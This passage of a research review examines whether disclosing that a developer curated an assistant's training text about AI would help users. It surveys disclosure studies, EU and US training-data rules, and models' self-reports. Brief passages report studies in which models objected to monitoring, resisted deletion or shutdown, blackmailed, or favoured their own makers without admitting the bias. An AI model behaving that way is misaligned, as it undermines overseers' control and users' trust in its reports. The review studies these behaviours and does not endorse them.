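| Chart, compared with no chart | No clear change | Less equal |
| Bias stated, no chart | No clear change | No clear change |
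| Bias stated and women's colleges identified, no chart | Yes | No clear change |
| Bias stated, with a chart | Yes | More equal |
| Bias stated and women's colleges identified, with a chart | Yes | More equal |
| Chart and both disclosures, compared with none of them | Yes | No clear change |

The charts made decisions less equal, apparently because they gave people reasons to accept the model's predictions. Disclosure partly reversed this effect. People who got both the charts and the disclosure recognised the bias more often than people who got neither, but their decisions were no fairer.

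These participants knew the direction of the bias and its size across ten applicants, which is more than most disclosures reveal. But the disclosure could not show which women the model had wrongly marked down, so they had no rule for correcting individual cases, unlike the homeowner, who only had to add 10 points to the builder's figure. Some participants trusted the model anyway, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

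Every participant received the bias disclosure, so there was no control group. The researchers had to compare each person's decisions before and after the disclosure, and practice may have affected the later ones. The groups were also small (45 to 69 people), so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit.

### How similar are these tasks to a chatbot's answers?

People who learned nothing from the training pictures could still catch the face-reading system's mistakes, because anyone can see whether a face looks happy. If an assistant tells a user that a proposed AI law is unnecessary, the user has no obvious mistake to notice, and experts may disagree about the law. The user would depend more on information about how the assistant was trained, but the experiments give little reason to think users could make use of it.

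The link between data and behaviour was also simpler in the experiments. If all the sad faces in a training set are Black, anyone who notices the pattern can easily predict how the system might go wrong. The effects of text about AI can surprise even specialists, as the effect of extra stories about bad AIs surprised Tice and colleagues. Participants could look over a sample of faces in a minute, but nobody could get a fair impression of hundreds of billions of tokens that way.

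These differences make the findings about noticing and understanding fairly persuasive, since people who struggle with an easy case will probably struggle with a harder one. The findings about trust are less certain to apply to chatbots. A face-reading system gives a one-word answer, while a chatbot gives reasons that might persuade people whatever they think of its training.

### Labels about a chatbot's maker or politics

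Researchers do not seem to have tested the effect of telling users how a developer selected a language model's training text. The closest studies told users where a chatbot comes from or which way it is biased.

In April 2026, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (*The persuasive power of large language models*, 2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot for three rounds about government surveillance or the effects of social media. The researchers introduced the chatbot as either "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Everyone talked to the same OpenAI model, instructed to argue against the person's opening view.

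Average agreement with the chatbot's position rose from 25 to 36 out of 100, and the chatbot's stated country made no significant difference. People who read that the chatbot was Chinese rated its good intentions 0.26 standard deviations lower beforehand, but thought it just as competent. They did not argue back more, and their ratings of its objectivity afterwards were not clearly lower. The researchers excluded the 40 people who could not recall the chatbot's name or country, so overlooking the label can't explain these results.

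The results rule out a difference in persuasion larger than about 0.28 standard deviations, but a smaller one is possible. The introductions also praised both products as advanced technology and did not mention bias. Participants who distrusted a Chinese company had to guess how the company might affect a conversation about social media, and it may have had no effect.

Telling people explicitly that a chatbot is politically biased has a stronger effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people discussed a misconception with a chatbot, some of them after such a warning. The stronger of two warnings lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations, their willingness to repeat the exercise by 0.20, and their trust in AI chatbots in general by 0.10. The warnings also reduced how much the chatbot actually persuaded people.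 Since it was challenging a misconception, people who resisted it were likely to end up further from the truth.

Users may have less political influence to resist when an assistant has not been told to persuade them. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to argue for one side shifted users' political attitudes, while a model that simply answered questions had no detectable influence. The researchers suggest future work on telling people about a model's leanings before they talk to it.

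### What the EU requires developers to publish

Developers publish more about training data than they did in 2025, but no rule clearly requires them to say that they changed the balance of text on a particular subject. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirement. Developers of general-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots, must publish a summary of their training content on a standard form, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

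The form covers every stage of training, including post-training. Most of its questions are about where the data came from, and only a few are about what the developer did with it. The table shows how the form would apply to the main ways of curating text about AI.

| What the developer did | What the form asks for |
|---|---|
| Used only part of a large public dataset | The general approach to selecting that part |
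| Removed pages about AI from its own web crawl | The kinds of content and sites crawled, and the main domain names |
| Added AI-written documents about AI | Whether it used such data, in what medium, and which models generated it |
| Changed the share of text about AI | The total amount of text, in one of three ranges |

The entry for public datasets comes closest to covering curation, but a developer might satisfy it by writing "we filtered for quality and safety." The token ranges are very broad. The middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens and would include all four of Tice and colleagues' models, which had about 550 billion tokens each. If the same model had written the synthetic documents about good AIs and those about bad AIs, the developer could also give identical answers for both sets.

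The Commission left these details out deliberately. Its notice says that the form protects trade secrets, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models", and that developers need not reveal the exact mix of sources. A section on removing illegal content excludes ordinary choices about which data to use. Developers may add more in optional comment boxes.

Open Future, which had proposed its own version of the form, objects in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission replaced precise figures on the size and composition of datasets with approximate ranges. Even precise figures might not help someone who wants to know why an assistant sounds optimistic about AI. The form is mainly meant to help people enforce their legal rights, including people such as authors who want to know whether a developer used their books. The notice also mentions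 consumers and researchers, but helping users judge a model's answers is not one of its aims.

### How well developers comply

The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has been able to enforce it only since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Few developers had published summaries of their training content by January 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched that month and found five documents to assess, including one from Microsoft that may not have been meant as an official summary. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. At that time, users had to rely on model cards, the documents that developers release with their models. According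 to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 described the training data only very briefly.

Enforcement seems to have made a difference. By early December 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by Blankvoort and colleagues' research group, the AI Accountability Lab, listed 80 summaries, though 46 more models still appeared to lack one. The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public initiative, got an A and an A+. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+. The EU's AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied.

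The summaries are often vague. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for giving a date up to which it collected "some data", and Microsoft for listing steps it "may use" to filter out illegal content. No developer had named the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them.

The grades measure how well developers answered the form's questions, so a summary could earn an excellent grade and still leave readers unaware that the developer had added thousands of stories about trustworthy AIs.

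### Rules in the United States

California's training-data law, AB 2013, comes closer to requiring disclosure of curation. Developers of generative AI must say whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified their datasets, and for what purpose. Read literally, this could cover removing or adding text about AI. But the law requires only a high-level summary. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic as general, without details of individual datasets.

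A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can readily find out about them. Unlike most of these rules, the order concerns slant directly.

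The order also called for guidance that lets vendors show what judgements they have built into a model by disclosing its standing instructions, specifications, evaluations or other documents. A vendor could probably comply under that wording without describing the balance of the model's training text. The disclosure would also go to the agency buying the model, and the employees who use the model might never see it.

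The most informative accounts of curated text are voluntary. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, for example, describes the kinds of documents the company added to the training data, why it added them and how they changed the model's behaviour. None of these rules clearly requires that much detail. But a company can choose which experiments to publish, can stop publishing at any time, and writes such papers mainly for other researchers.

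### Who reads these documents?

No study seems to have counted how many users read summaries of training data, but the number is probably very small. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab were looking for the summaries and say they still found several only by accident. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from the documents about its models. Even with a public register of payments to US doctors, nearly all patients did not know what their own doctor had received.

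Documentation is also often missing. Liang and colleagues, cited by Blankvoort and colleagues, found that only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face, a large website for sharing AI models, had a model card.

People may also see little reason to look at explanations of training data. All 27 of Anik and Bunt's participants wanted them for systems that make important decisions, but 22 saw no need for them in low-stakes uses such as video recommendations. Someone asking a chatbot about an AI law may also think the stakes are low.

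A document that users ignore could still protect them if journalists and researchers read it. Developers might avoid choices about training text that would embarrass them in the news, much as some Massachusetts doctors seem to have changed their prescribing to avoid appearing biased. But this would work only if developers had to reveal those choices, and a list of sources and size ranges does not reveal them.

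The EU's AI Act doesn't require chatbots to tell users about training data during a conversation either. In an ordinary conversation, the only notice it requires is the AI label. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers should publish a summary of the training data on their official website and wherever they distribute the model. Some newer transparency measures are invisible to readers. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Anthropic will watermark text from future Claude models with a mark that only a detection tool can see.

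## Telling users that an assistant's text about AI was curated: what the evidence predicts

No study seems to have tested what happens when a developer tells users that it curated an assistant's training text about AI. The predictions below are therefore inferences from research on other disclosures, and some rest on a single experiment.

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether AI could escape human control. Much depends on which notice the developer shows them first.

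| Notice | Wording |
|---|---|
| General | "We carefully curated the data used to train this assistant." |
| Topic | "We curated the text about AI used to train this assistant." |
| Purpose | "We added articles and stories about AIs that behave well, so that this assistant would behave well too. Its answers about AI may be more optimistic as a result." |
| Measured | The purpose notice, plus "The assistant puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 8%. The same model without this text puts it at 12%." |

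The percentages are invented because no developer seems to have published such a comparison. Even the word "optimistic" in the purpose notice is a guess until someone checks it.

### Does curated text change what an assistant says about AI?

Training text can change a model's stated beliefs. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of one model on invented articles, papers and forum threads about how people use chatbots. The tasks were the same in every set of documents, but in one set most users wanted to help others and in another most wanted to exploit them. Each model's stated beliefs about users came to match its documents, and some shift appeared even when the documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text. Models trained on the documents about exploitative users also rated the whole world as less good and less safe, and the training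 affected models' statements about AI companies and safety training.

Text about AIs themselves can have similar side effects. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports that models Chua and colleagues trained on text claiming consciousness then objected to having their reasoning monitored and expressed sadness about being shut down, although the training text mentioned neither. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on plain statements about what the word "I" refers to, after removing anything that expressed a preference. Models that learned "you are your parameters" became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those parameters. Monitoring and shutdown are also subjects of AI policy, so text that changes a model's attitude to them could plausibly change its answers about an AI law.

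Kutasov and colleagues come closest to testing this on a commercial assistant. Models that had learned more from the documents about Claude's constitution gave answers about their values that matched the constitution more closely, and they also blackmailed less. Their answers and behavior changed together, unlike in the trading-ship experiment by Baines and colleagues. But the questions were about the models' own values, not about how dangerous AI is.

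Curated text could well affect answers about AI risk, but the direction is hard to predict. Kumar and colleagues' documents presented claims as established facts, whereas a story in which an AI considers deceiving its developers and decides against it contains no claim about how often AIs deceive people.

Comparing different companies' assistants won't show whether curated text had an effect, because a gap between two assistants could easily come from something else. In Kauk's data, the typical estimate of existential risk rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which are usually more capable.

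A developer could run a much better test on its own model. Tice and colleagues found that adding synthetic documents only in the last 1% of a base model's training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout (15% misaligned choices after post-training, compared with 13%). A developer could therefore copy a nearly finished base model, train one copy on the curated text and the other on ordinary text, give both the same post-training, and ask them the same questions. The questions would cost little, since Kauk needed only about 3,300 requests to survey hundreds of models. Most of the expense would come from post-training the second copy.

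### What each notice would probably do

The table applies to a notice shown on a card before the conversation. If the notice were in a document on the developer's website, hardly anyone would see it, so its wording would make little difference to users.

| | General | Topic | Purpose | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Most users | Most users | Most users, but fewer read all of it | Most users, but fewer read all of it |
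| Understanding | Poor | They know the subject but must guess the direction | Most grasp the suggested direction | Many also grasp the size |
| Trust | Same or higher | Same or slightly lower | Could go either way | Probably lower for answers about AI |
| Reliance | Same | Same or slightly lower | Somewhat lower | Lower, mainly on the measured question |
| Better belief or decision | No | Unlikely | Only for some users, and only if the answers are too optimistic | Probably, on the measured question |

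The prediction about noticing is based on Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, in which nearly all participants remembered a short AI label on a similar card. People often skip longer text, as most did with the risk statement in the allergy-drug advertisement.

Users will probably understand the general notice poorly, because people struggle even when they have more information. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, most participants who were shown skewed training pictures saw no problem with them. The topic notice at least tells users which answers to think about, but some will assume that the developer removed alarming material, and others that it removed nonsense.

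The purpose notice could raise or lower trust because it combines a worrying admission with a reassuring reason. Many users will be glad that the developer tried to make the assistant behave well. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice halved their chatbot's influence but included no such reassurance, so a notice about curated text would probably reduce the assistant's influence less.

Lower trust might not reduce reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a research tool that links an AI's claims to the evidence for them. Its 26 participants trusted the AI 0.44 standard deviations less with this tool than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on the AI did not change significantly. The study was too small to rule out a moderate change. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people said they would rely less on a chatbot's advice after a debriefing about its manipulative tactics. But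 this was a stated intention, and admitting to curating text is much milder than admitting to manipulating someone.

A recent investment experiment gives a stronger reason to expect little change. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest, which put participants in much the same position as the client who hears "I earn 5% on this fund".

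The best evidence for the measured notice comes from an experiment on detecting lies. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read transcripts from a game show and used an AI's advice to judge who was telling the truth. Those who relied on a poor adviser without knowing its quality did worse than they would have alone. Their performance recovered when the researchers revealed how accurate the adviser was. A good adviser helped people whether or not they knew its accuracy, so the disclosure did not put them off good advice.

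In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, by contrast, stating exactly how biased a model was did not improve people's decisions on its own. But those participants had to apply an overall figure to individual applicants. A user who reads "8% with this text, 12% without" already has the answer the assistant would have given to that question without the text. The same figures would help much less with a question such as whether to support a proposed AI law. The user would know that the assistant is a little more optimistic than it might have been, but not which of its arguments to discount.

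If the developer has measured the difference, the assistant could also mention both figures when someone asks about the risk. That would help users who had forgotten the notice.

### Would effects found with human advisers carry over?

Social pressure probably matters less when the adviser is a machine. The choosers studied by Sah and colleagues gave in most often when the person who would benefit was watching, and the patients in *Insinuation Anxiety* worried about offending a doctor. A chatbot has no prize at stake, and users can close the window. MIT Sloan describes research by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang in which people were more likely to turn to AI for professional advice when they were embarrassed, because the AI doesn't judge them. People who don't fear a chatbot's judgement are unlikely to worry about offending it.

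But people also follow machines for other reasons. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral decisions, AI recommendations that came with reasons changed people's answers about as often as the majority view of other participants did. People who read the AI's reasons seemed to really change their minds, while those who followed the human majority seemed to yield to pressure. Many who saw the AI's answers without reasons dismissed the AI as a "soulless machine". Assistants nearly always give reasons, so they can persuade without social pressure, and making refusal easier would not remove that influence.

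Users may also be less suspicious of a machine than of a person. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) found that people distrust experts who never change their advice, because they suspect bias, and experts who do change it, because they suspect ignorance. People were considerably more willing to follow the advice when it came from an algorithm, perhaps because they assume that an algorithm has no motives. If so, a notice about the developer's choices might have more effect than a similar notice about a human adviser, because it would alert users to a motive they had not considered.

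The general notice seems likely to signal expertise too, because people already use "carefully curated" as praise for a museum or a wine list. Like the payment notice on the blog, it could therefore raise trust in the answers it is meant to make users question. Replacing "carefully curated" with "chose" would remove some of the praise, but users might still assume that a company chooses its data well.

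### How developers might respond

A developer might feel freer to curate after telling users about it, as the coin-jar advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate. It might also add more optimistic text to make up for users' discounting, but it would be hard to judge how much to add, because developers can't easily predict how curated text affects an assistant's answers.

Deterrence seems more likely than either, at least if the notice is specific. Developers can choose not to curate, and in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, people who could refuse a conflict of interest often did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it. This clearly helped the estimators. It's less clear that deterring curation would help an assistant's users, because curated text can make the assistant safer. If a developer stopped curating to avoid an awkward notice, users might get slightly less slanted answers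 from a less trustworthy assistant.

A purpose notice would mainly discourage curation that a developer would be ashamed of, while a general notice would deter nobody. A developer could easily publish "We added this text so that the assistant would not blackmail people" but would hesitate to publish "We added this text to make our industry look safe." The purpose notice works only if the stated purpose is true, so someone would have to audit it.

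### Can users just ask the assistant?

A user could skip the notice and ask the assistant, "Has your training made you too optimistic about AI?" Recent research suggests the user would learn little from the answer.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of test, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. With only a description of the situation, the correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04, which is close to guessing. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but was just as high (0.28) when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. The predictions therefore seem to have reflected how AIs tend to behave, with very little specific to the model itself. The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage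 points lower for themselves than for a generic AI. Larger, newer models were no better at describing themselves. The study did not ask models about their training data, but a model that can't predict how often it gives in to objections probably can't describe how a set of documents changed its opinions.

Assistants sometimes mention a conflict of interest and give a slanted answer anyway. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Claude models often mentioned the conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected their estimate. OpenAI's models showed no bias towards their own company on this question.

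The answer can also depend on how the user asks. Kutasov and colleagues found that after training on the constitution documents, models gave different answers to "what do you think?" and "what does Claude think?", a difference that remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. In *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), models lost most of their trained self-descriptions when the researchers removed the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant. This suggests that the descriptions are part of the assistant character a model has learned to play and are weak evidence about the underlying model.

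A model that is told about its training may not be able to correct for it either. Kumar and colleagues told their models that they had been trained on false information, but the models' beliefs about users still differed in line with the documents they were trained on.

Specialists have better tools. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. Researchers train the add-on on many models with deliberately planted behaviours, then use it on new models. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tried it on models with seven hidden behaviours, such as switching to French after a secret code. The add-on found some of them, but when it missed one it usually described a behaviour that the model didn't have. Their own version, which they train separately for each model, gave some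 correct reports for all seven behaviours and about half as many false ones. This version needs the model's parameters and the data used to fine-tune it, so an auditor with the developer's cooperation could use it but an ordinary user could not. A slight optimism about AI may also be harder to find than a sudden change of language.

If a developer includes an accurate summary of the curated text in an assistant's instructions, the assistant can repeat that summary to anyone who asks. Users would then be relying on the developer's records rather than on the assistant's knowledge of itself.

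### Reasons to disclose that don't depend on protecting users

People may have a right to know how a company shaped the source they are consulting, whatever they do with the information. Patients at the Cleveland Clinic wanted to know about their doctors' payments even though the disclosure letter changed little. Someone who asks an assistant whether to leave their job because of AI might reasonably feel misled if they later learned that the developer had chosen much of the assistant's training text about AI. They might also object to the practice itself and prefer another product, even if the answers were the same.

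One reply is that the right to know doesn't require a notice in every conversation. A clear public document would respect that right without leading people to distrust good answers, as Sah and Feiler's participants distrusted good advice when an honest adviser disclosed a bonus. People would need to be able to find the document, so a short link beside the chat window, leading to a full account, seems a sensible compromise. The right to know also counts against the general notice, since someone who reads it as a mark of quality may end up less well informed.

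Disclosure can also help people with more time and skill than the typical user. Researchers can train models with and without the disclosed text, as Tice and colleagues did. Regulators can check whether documents that a developer calls safety training also promote its products, and journalists can ask why a particular kind of criticism is missing. These readers need far more than a one-sentence disclosure. They need samples of the documents, the amount of text, when in training the developer used it and why, and any test results.

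Developers have reasons to withhold some of this. The mix of training data is a trade secret, which the EU's form already protects. Disclosure could also be unsafe. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may want to filter out detailed discussions of how humans monitor a model's reasoning, since a model trained on them might work out when it was being watched. A public list of everything removed for this reason would be a useful guide for the next model trained on the web. Giving auditors confidential access would address both concerns, but the public would then have to trust the auditors.

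Another objection is that a notice could become an excuse for doing nothing else. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) calls in its subtitle for a shift "from revealing to resolving conflicts of interest". For curated text, resolving the conflict means checking whether the assistant's answers are slanted and correcting any that are.

### Measuring the slant and fixing it

Outsiders can already detect some kinds of slant. For *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper asked each model about bad news in 25 ways and compared how it treated its own maker with how it treated other companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their makers, but the study found no evidence that models from Alibaba, Meta and Google did. As *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) points out, a model's slant can also change from one release to the next, so somebody has to keep measuring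 it.

This method works because researchers can check each company's models against the others. Slant about AI risk may be harder to detect because companies could share it. The estimates in Kauk's study were already close together, and newer models agreed more closely than older ones. A user who asks a second assistant will probably get a similar answer and may wrongly take the agreement as confirmation. To find a shared slant, researchers would need to compare versions of the same model with and without the curated text. A regulator could require developers to make that comparison and let an independent laboratory check it.

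A good test of an assistant would include summaries, edited essays and career advice as well as a request for a percentage estimate of AI risk. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers had models improve people's posts on controversial topics. The edits shifted the posts' positions in ways that did not always match the opinions the models gave when asked directly. Similarly, an assistant might give a sober estimate of AI risk but still steer people towards AI when they ask about something else. Trabelsi and colleagues found that when models gave open-ended advice on investments, degrees, careers or start-ups, they usually ranked AI first if they mentioned it.

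A developer that found a slant could rewrite the curated documents, train the model on more balanced answers or change its instructions, but it would need to test each fix. When Betley and colleagues instructed coding agents to grade other models' work fairly, Anthropic's agent stopped favouring particular models but OpenAI's didn't. A successful fix would protect even people who never read a notice, much as alternating the search results did in the election experiment.

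The model without curated text shows how the assistant would otherwise have answered, but it isn't a neutral standard, because ordinary web text contains decades of stories about murderous robots. If the curated version gives 8% and the other gives 12%, the curated version could be closer to the truth. Experts can't settle the matter, since their estimates range from 0% to 100%. The comparison can therefore show that a developer's choices changed the answer, but not that they made it worse. For subjects with checkable answers, such as salaries, researchers can check which version is more accurate.

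Published scores might also give developers a reason to compete on fairness. Deck and Tracy suggest that concern for reputation may work better than disclosure. But reputation depends on customers being able to judge advisers, and users of assistants would need someone else to measure fairness for them.

### The missing experiment

The experiment would have two stages. In the first, researchers would make two versions of a capable assistant that differ only in the curated text about AI used to train them, and compare their answers to several hundred questions. The comparison would show whether there is any slant to disclose and provide real figures for the measured notice. Tice and colleagues' models would be adequate for a pilot, but they are too weak to hold a convincing conversation about AI policy.

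In the second stage, people would state their views on some questions about AI, discuss them with one of the assistants and then answer again. Seven groups would be enough:

| Assistant | Notice |
|---|---|
| With curated text | None |
| With curated text | General |
| With curated text | Topic |
| With curated text | Purpose |
| With curated text | Measured |
| Without curated text | None |
| Without curated text | Purpose |

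The sixth group would get the answers the assistant gives without curated text, and would serve as the baseline for the others. The last group would show how much harm a warning does when there is nothing to correct. Its notice would be false, so the researchers would have to tell participants afterwards. The notices should appear on the page, not in the assistant's instructions, where they might change its answers.

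Researchers could measure all five outcomes:

| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Participants pick the notice they saw from a list |
| Understanding | They say which way the curated text might have moved the answers, and by how much |
| Trust | They rate the assistant's honesty and its competence separately, so that an expertise cue shows up |
| Reliance | How far their opinions move towards the assistant's |
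| Better belief or decision | How close they end up to people who started with similar views and used the other assistant without a notice, plus their accuracy on questions with known answers |

Comparing people who started with similar views matters because discounting can harm some people even when the average improves, as happened with the two homeowners. Some questions should be about topics unrelated to AI, such as tax or cooking, to check whether the notice makes people distrust the assistant's answers on them.

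The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 16/d².

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice about intent had an effect of d = 0.25, or 6.8 points out of 100. Detecting an effect of that size would take 256 people per group, or 1,792 across seven groups. But their chatbot was trying to persuade people, so there was more influence to remove than there would be with curated text. If curated text shifts users by 2.7 points and a notice removes half of that, the effect is about 1.35 points, or d = 0.05. Detecting it would take 6,400 people per group, or 44,800 in total.

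A smaller study, with about 500 people in each group as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, could easily show no effect from a notice about curated text even if the notice had removed the entire 2.7-point slant.

Asking for people's views before the conversation would reduce the number of participants needed. If their answers before and after correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts that number by 64%, to about 2,300 in each group. Researchers could also begin with only the measured notice and the two groups without a notice. If the most informative wording doesn't bring people closer to the answers they would have reached with the other assistant, vaguer wordings are unlikely to.
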